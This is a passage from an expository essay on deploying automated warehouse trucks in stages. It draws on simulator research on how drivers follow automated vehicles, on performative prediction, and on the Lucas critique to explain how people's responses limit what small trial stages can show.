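Averages can also change without any adaptation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator while automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the vehicles the program added. As the share of trucks rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share, so the drop came from having more trucks to follow, not from drivers becoming more careful. A model with separate rules for following cars and trucks could have predicted this.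 But each person drove for only about half an hour in total, so the experiment can't rule out that drivers adapt over months.

### Releasing the truck in stages

Since old data can't show how people will respond, the company can release the policy gradually. It might start with one truck on one shift, then run three trucks, then ten. Before each stage, the engineers write down the exit rate, near misses and prediction errors they expect. They move on only if the results from a fixed number of runs agree with these figures. If not, they return to the previous stage. Releasing the policy gradually limits the damage from a wrong claim and provides the first data from P_π.

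*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a related choice between deploying an updated model, which shifts the data again, and collecting more data first. Developers can't learn how deployment changes the data without deploying, but deploying too eagerly can shift the data so much that refitting can't keep up. For the warehouse, this favours keeping each policy in place long enough to measure people's response before changing it.

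The size of each stage limits the evidence it provides. After 1,000 runs without a tipped truck, the 95% upper limit on the tipping rate is still 0.3% per run. Some dangers also appear only at a larger scale. A single automated truck never meets another at a crossing, but the number of pairs that could meet grows from one with two trucks to 45 with ten.

People's response may also depend on the number of trucks. Staff may watch a single new truck with curiosity but stop noticing the trucks when there are ten. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that drivers may change their gaps and tactics as automated cars become more common, and that no large datasets yet follow this change over time. Success with three trucks is therefore only indirect evidence of how ten would perform.

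The company also cannot count on small steps producing small changes. Lucas calls the hope that people will adapt slowly "both false and misleading", because some policies change behaviour at once. His example is a temporary income tax surcharge, which immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend. In the warehouse, a rumour that the trucks always stop could, within a day, change how everyone walks.

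Slow adaptation causes the opposite problem, because a stage may end before people have finished adapting. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two times produces the same data, which won't be true while staff are still adapting. The engineers should keep counting exits after the last stage. Withdrawing the trucks may not restore the old conditions, because staff who have got used to automated trucks may keep stepping out in front of human drivers.
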